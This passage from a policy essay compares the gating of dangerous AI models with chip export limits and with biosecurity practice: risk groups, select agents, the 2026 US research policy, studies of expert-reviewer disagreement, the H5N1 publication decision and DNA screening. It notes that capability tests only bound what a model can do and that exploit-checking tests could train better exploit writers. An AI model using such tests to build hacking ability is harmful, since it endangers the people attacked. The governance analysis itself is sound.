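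AI developers and regulators could combine the two approaches, using a number to decide which models need a full assessment and then a description to assign each one a tier. The number doesn't need to be very accurate, because a false alarm leads only to more testing, so it can be set low enough to catch every model that might be dangerous. It could be a limit on training compute, preferably together with a cheap rule-out test to catch smaller models that are unusually good at hacking. The limit would still need regular revision, and the history of the export limits on computers suggests that officials should publish their reasons each time and let an outside auditor criticise them.

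### Why a model is harder to classify than a chip

A chip's specification is fixed when the manufacturer makes it. If its total processing performance is 4,700, better software may help a customer get closer to that figure, but it can't raise the chip to 5,000. A chip below the export limit therefore stays below it, and a laboratory can check a few samples and be fairly confident about the rest of the shipment.

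A model's test score is closer to a lower bound on what the model can do. The developer can copy the weights perfectly, but each copy's abilities also depend on the scaffold, the token budget and any later training. Unlike a certificate for a chip, a certificate for a model would therefore have to state the test conditions and expire after a while.

The difference is smaller for groups of chips, because a customer can connect many weak ones into a powerful system. BIS had to respond with a threshold for performance density and then with its rule on linked data centres. Even so, officials can add up the chips' performance to get a maximum for the whole system. No measurement of an AI model gives a comparable maximum for its ability to hack or to help someone make a weapon, so people have to judge how much ability the tests may have missed.

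## What biosecurity shows about gating by expert judgement

Biologists have had to rely on expert judgement for decades because they can't test most of the harms they fear. For example, nobody can release an altered virus to see whether it causes a pandemic. Experts instead judge how dangerous an organism or experiment is, and their decisions affect who may work on it, where, and with whose funding.

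### What each classification controls

Risk groups rank microorganisms by the harm they could do to laboratory staff and the public. Group 1 organisms are unlikely to cause disease. Group 4 organisms cause severe disease, often spread easily, and usually have no effective treatment. Laboratories have a separate scale of biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4. Level 1 is a basic teaching laboratory. At level 4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into closed cabinets. An organism's risk group is the usual starting point for choosing the biosafety level.

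The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that could be used as weapons, and a laboratory needs federal registration to hold one. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), laboratories must control access and keep an inventory, and everyone with access needs an FBI background check. Violations are punishable by up to ten years in prison. Since 2012, the agents of greatest concern, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, have been classed as Tier 1. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must also assess whether staff are trustworthy before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

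Dual-use reviewers assess whether someone could misuse the results of a legitimate experiment. Their assessment can affect the experiment's funding, the precautions it requires and sometimes whether its results are published.

### American policy since 2024

In May 2024, the US government published a policy that combined its rules on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an organism more harmful, and called for a new policy within 120 days. The United States Government (2026) issued that policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The select agent rules remain in force.

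The new policy replaces lists of organisms with a description of outcomes. It bans federal funding for research that has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment, if the work could also seriously harm society. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome needs a review. The researcher classifies the project first. If it may qualify, a panel of at least five experts at the institution weighs its risks and benefits, and an independent federal body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation.

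ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary, calls the result "a single, clear standard". But the policy explains "has the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts. If one reviewer takes that to mean at least 1% and another at least 10%, they will disagree about an experiment with a 5% chance of a dangerous outcome. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept such projects on hold until the agency, the main American funder of medical research, had issued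 its own guidance, for which the policy allowed 120 days.

A review body can judge only the projects that someone sends it. Reason (2025) reports that an earlier federal panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. This could mean that the panel was lenient, or that researchers and funders had already decided most risky projects didn't qualify for review. In a survey of American institutions, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* found that those with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report doing dual-use research of concern. Institutions that do riskier research may hire more biosafety staff, or larger teams may recognise more of the risky projects.

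The new policy deals with this problem by letting the federal body audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers have declared outside its scope each year.

### The same organism on three national lists

*Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) compares the risk groups that American, European and Chinese authorities gave to the same organisms. China numbers its groups in reverse, so the table converts them to the scale where 4 is the most dangerous.

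| Organism | United States (NIH) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies virus | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kyasanur Forest disease virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis virus | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Tian and Zheng's tables include 42 organisms that all three lists assign to a group. If we take the strictest group each list gives to any strain of an organism, the lists agree on 25 organisms and differ by one group on 15. For the other two, the eastern and western equine encephalitis viruses, each list gives a different group. The lists have changed since 2014, so these figures show how far careful authorities can differ but don't describe the current lists.

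Some differences have good reasons. China's strictest group includes agents that nobody has found in the country, so the same organism can reasonably rank higher there than where it is common. Other differences come from the definitions. The World Health Organization (WHO) describes a group 3 organism as one that doesn't ordinarily spread from person to person, whereas China describes it as one that spreads relatively easily.

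Agreement between lists can also be misleading, because authorities read each other's lists. For example, the base score in the EU's separate ranking of possible weapons takes the American categories into account. Three lists that agree may therefore reflect fewer than three independent judgements.

Anthrax shows why a classification needs a stated purpose. It is in group 2 of the American risk groups, alongside many common infections, because those groups rate the danger to laboratory staff and the community, and anthrax is treatable and doesn't normally pass between people. As a weapon, it is in the highest category on the American, European and Russian lists. Both ratings are defensible, but it would be a serious mistake to use the risk group to decide how well to guard stored samples.

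### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* explains that the WHO's 2004 biosafety manual matched each risk group to a biosafety level, so a group 3 organism needed a level 3 laboratory. This rule was easy to apply, but the WHO concluded that it had encouraged a misconception, because the real risk also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. Growing a large culture of a bacterium is far more dangerous than testing a patient's blood for antibodies to it. A fixed rule can also force a small hospital to choose between an expensive laboratory it can't maintain and not doing the test.

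The fourth edition, from 2020, therefore starts from an assessment of the particular work. It has three sets of precautions. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* (Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) lists them as core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment.

Common antibiotics treat scrub typhus, a fever that mites transmit, but the United States, Britain, Australia and several other countries put the bacteria that cause it in group 3. Blacksell and colleagues argue for group 2, with stricter precautions for large volumes and for procedures that could put the bacteria into the air. Their review also shows that countries can agree on the group and still set different precautions. American guidelines recommend a level 2 laboratory for antibody tests and level 3 for growing the bacteria, while British rules require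 level 3 for all work with confirmed samples.

Case-by-case assessment fits the danger better, but it replaces one published list with thousands of local decisions. The United States is considering a similar change. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft biosafety policy asked whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified organisms.

### How often expert reviewers agree

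There is little evidence on how consistent those local decisions are. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how calls for risk–benefit reviews spread in the 2000s with little public explanation of how to conduct them.

The most direct test is *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). In this study, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students each assessed up to four real projects from a student genetic engineering competition. One project used insects to spread a protective virus among crops, and another made bacteria produce psilocybin, a hallucinogen. Each reviewer read a briefing of four to eight pages, answered questions adapted from the US government's guide, rated the risk from 1 to 5, and said which of eight precautions the team should take. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

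On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two experts chosen at random agreed on whether to recommend a precaution about 60% of the time, barely more than chance would produce. The experts recommended 2.43 of the eight precautions on average, or about 30%, and two people recommending precautions at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²).

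The experts' ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. Working through the official questions made little difference to the students' average ratings. When Greene and colleagues asked what share of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%.

The experts judged the projects individually, whereas real reviews normally involve committees whose members can question each other and the researchers. Greene and colleagues also chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. Both choices probably make the disagreement look larger than it is in ordinary practice.

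Committees might be more consistent than individual experts. Two of the eight experts who gave an opinion on the insect project wanted to stop it. If 25% of all experts think so, two individuals would agree about 62% of the time. Two committees of five that voted without discussion would reach the same verdict about 81% of the time, because each has only a 10% chance of containing a majority for stopping. But the committees gain this consistency by outvoting the minority, whether or not the minority is right. Greene and colleagues calculate that 24% of such committees wouldn't contain anyone who wanted to stop the project, so the objection might never come up.

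### The H5N1 papers

The best-known decision about dual-use research concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams submitted their results to leading journals.

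The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. On 30 March 2012, after reviewing revised versions of the two papers, it recommended publishing both in full. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

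Part of the evidence had changed. Fouchier's revision made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. Kawaoka's virus combined a single H5N1 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu, and it was not lethal to ferrets either. The board also heard new information, some of it confidential, about the risks and about how the results could help track dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The December advice depended on the authorities being able to share the missing details with scientists who needed them, but nobody had found a workable way to do so. Participants at a WHO meeting in February had already favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

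Defenders of publication argued that the danger already existed in nature. Kawaoka pointed out that some wild viruses carried some of the mutations, so health officials needed to know which mutations to look for. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed the reversal, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication and had given independent critics too little time. *National-Level Biosafety Norms Needed for Dual-Use Research* (Gronvall, 2014) lists the flu experiments among several that divided scientists, ethicists and policymakers.

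The board judged different manuscripts with different information the second time, so its reversal isn't clear evidence of unreliable judgement. The split vote on Fouchier's paper is more revealing, because all 18 members had the same evidence and a third of them disagreed with the rest. A committee of five drawn at random from the 18 would have had an 18% chance of a majority against full publication.

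The two possible errors also differed in whether they could be undone. The board corrected its December advice within four months, but nobody could withdraw the information once the journals had published the papers in May and June 2012.

### Why a gene sequence doesn't reveal the danger

Disagreement between experts would matter less if a machine could classify agents. By 2010, companies could make long stretches of DNA to order, so a customer might assemble a virus on the select agent list without obtaining a sample. A government advisory board had asked whether the select agent rules could cover sequences predicted to have dangerous properties, instead of a list of names. The National Research Council concluded that they couldn't, "now or in the foreseeable future".

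The committee's main reason was that danger depends on more than the sequence. It is easiest to predict what a single protein does, harder to predict how an organism behaves in a controlled environment, and harder still to predict how it will infect a host, evade the immune system and spread. The committee thought a reliable method could be decades away, possibly more than a century. Until then, experience with an organism would be the only reliable guide to its danger.

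Select agent status also depends on non-biological factors, such as likely economic damage and whether a vaccine is available. And organisms differ by degree, so no single trait separates pathogens from harmless microbes.

The committee also advised against a research programme on predicting which sequences are dangerous, because anyone who could do this could use the same method to design a dangerous one.

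The committee proposed keeping the list and defining more precisely which sequences count as each agent. For each agent, experts would list the essential genes and decide how closely a new sequence must match the known versions. To use invented numbers, a rule might cover any sequence that contains at least eight of an agent's ten essential genes, each at least 90% identical to a known version. Two DNA companies would then get the same answer for the same order. The answer wouldn't show whether the organism would live or infect anyone, and the committee did not claim otherwise. In the terms used for capability tests, the rule would be highly reliable but valid only for a narrow claim.

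For worrying sequences outside the list, the committee suggested a "yellow flag", a shared database that would warn companies and researchers without imposing legal duties. Experts could update it faster than a regulation. The committee offered both ideas for consideration, without recommending that the government adopt them. It did endorse earlier calls to rank the select agents by risk, which the government later did by creating Tier 1.

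American policy has since moved towards function: from 13 October 2026, a federal standard calls for companies that sell DNA to catch sequences that do something dangerous, even if they don't resemble a listed agent. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that the promised guidance had not appeared. Without it, two companies could easily disagree about the same order. The standard could still be consistent with the 2010 findings, because companies may be able to recognise a gene with a known harmful function without predicting how a whole organism would behave.

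### What AI developers could adopt

The select agent list is deliberately backward-looking. The National Research Council defended this on the grounds that a rule that can send people to prison should be based on dangers that experience has confirmed. AI thresholds that name a particular danger, such as help with known biological weapons, will also miss new ones. The July 2026 policy on pathogens uses outcomes instead of names, so more cases depend on how a reviewer interprets its wording. As with export limits, combining fixed rules with expert judgement seems better than relying on either alone. Certain test results could place a model in a tier automatically, and a panel could judge the doubtful cases.

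Developers could also measure how consistent their panels are, which would cost little compared with an uplift trial. Two panels would independently choose a tier based on the same file of test results. If they agree about 80% of the time, about 60 files would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within 10 percentage points. There aren't 60 suitable frontier models, but developers could create new cases by altering the results in old files. To distinguish general confusion from disagreement about hard cases, they should include some obviously safe and some obviously dangerous models, as Greene and colleagues recommend for future studies of biology reviewers.

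Greene and colleagues also suggest that reviewers write down their opinions before discussion, so that a confident or senior member can't set the direction. A safety group at an AI company could do this at its next meeting. Publishing the vote count afterwards would help outsiders too, since a 12 to 6 decision warrants an earlier retest than a unanimous one.

Borderline cases deserve most of the effort, and those that nobody has referred for review are the hardest to find. An AI regulator could look for them by auditing a share of "below threshold" verdicts, as the federal body may do with projects that researchers have declared harmless.

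The committee's warning about prediction and design applies to hacking tests in particular. A program that automatically checks whether an exploit works can also provide the reward signal for training a model to write better ones. Developers who share such tests widely may therefore help create the ability they want to detect.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Pathogens usually change slowly enough for a committee to keep up. The anthrax bacterium is about as dangerous now as it was when the government put it on the list, so a careful judgement can last for years. A judgement about an AI model goes out of date much sooner, and a 90-day review like the one for pathogen research could easily come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, so a 90-day review that began with the announcement would have ended about two months after the release.

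Inspectors can also visit a laboratory, compare the freezer's contents with the inventory, check the airflow and ask for records of who opened which door. Inspectors at an AI company could check who has access to the model's weights, but they couldn't tell from the files what the model can do. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so a complete inventory wouldn't prove that nobody had taken them.

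Panels that review AI models do have one considerable advantage over the board that judged the H5N1 papers, which could not order an experiment to find out whether the viruses would spread between people. A panel that is split over a model can ask for another hundred attempts at the disputed task, with the safeguards off and the model isolated from the internet, and vote again when it has the results.
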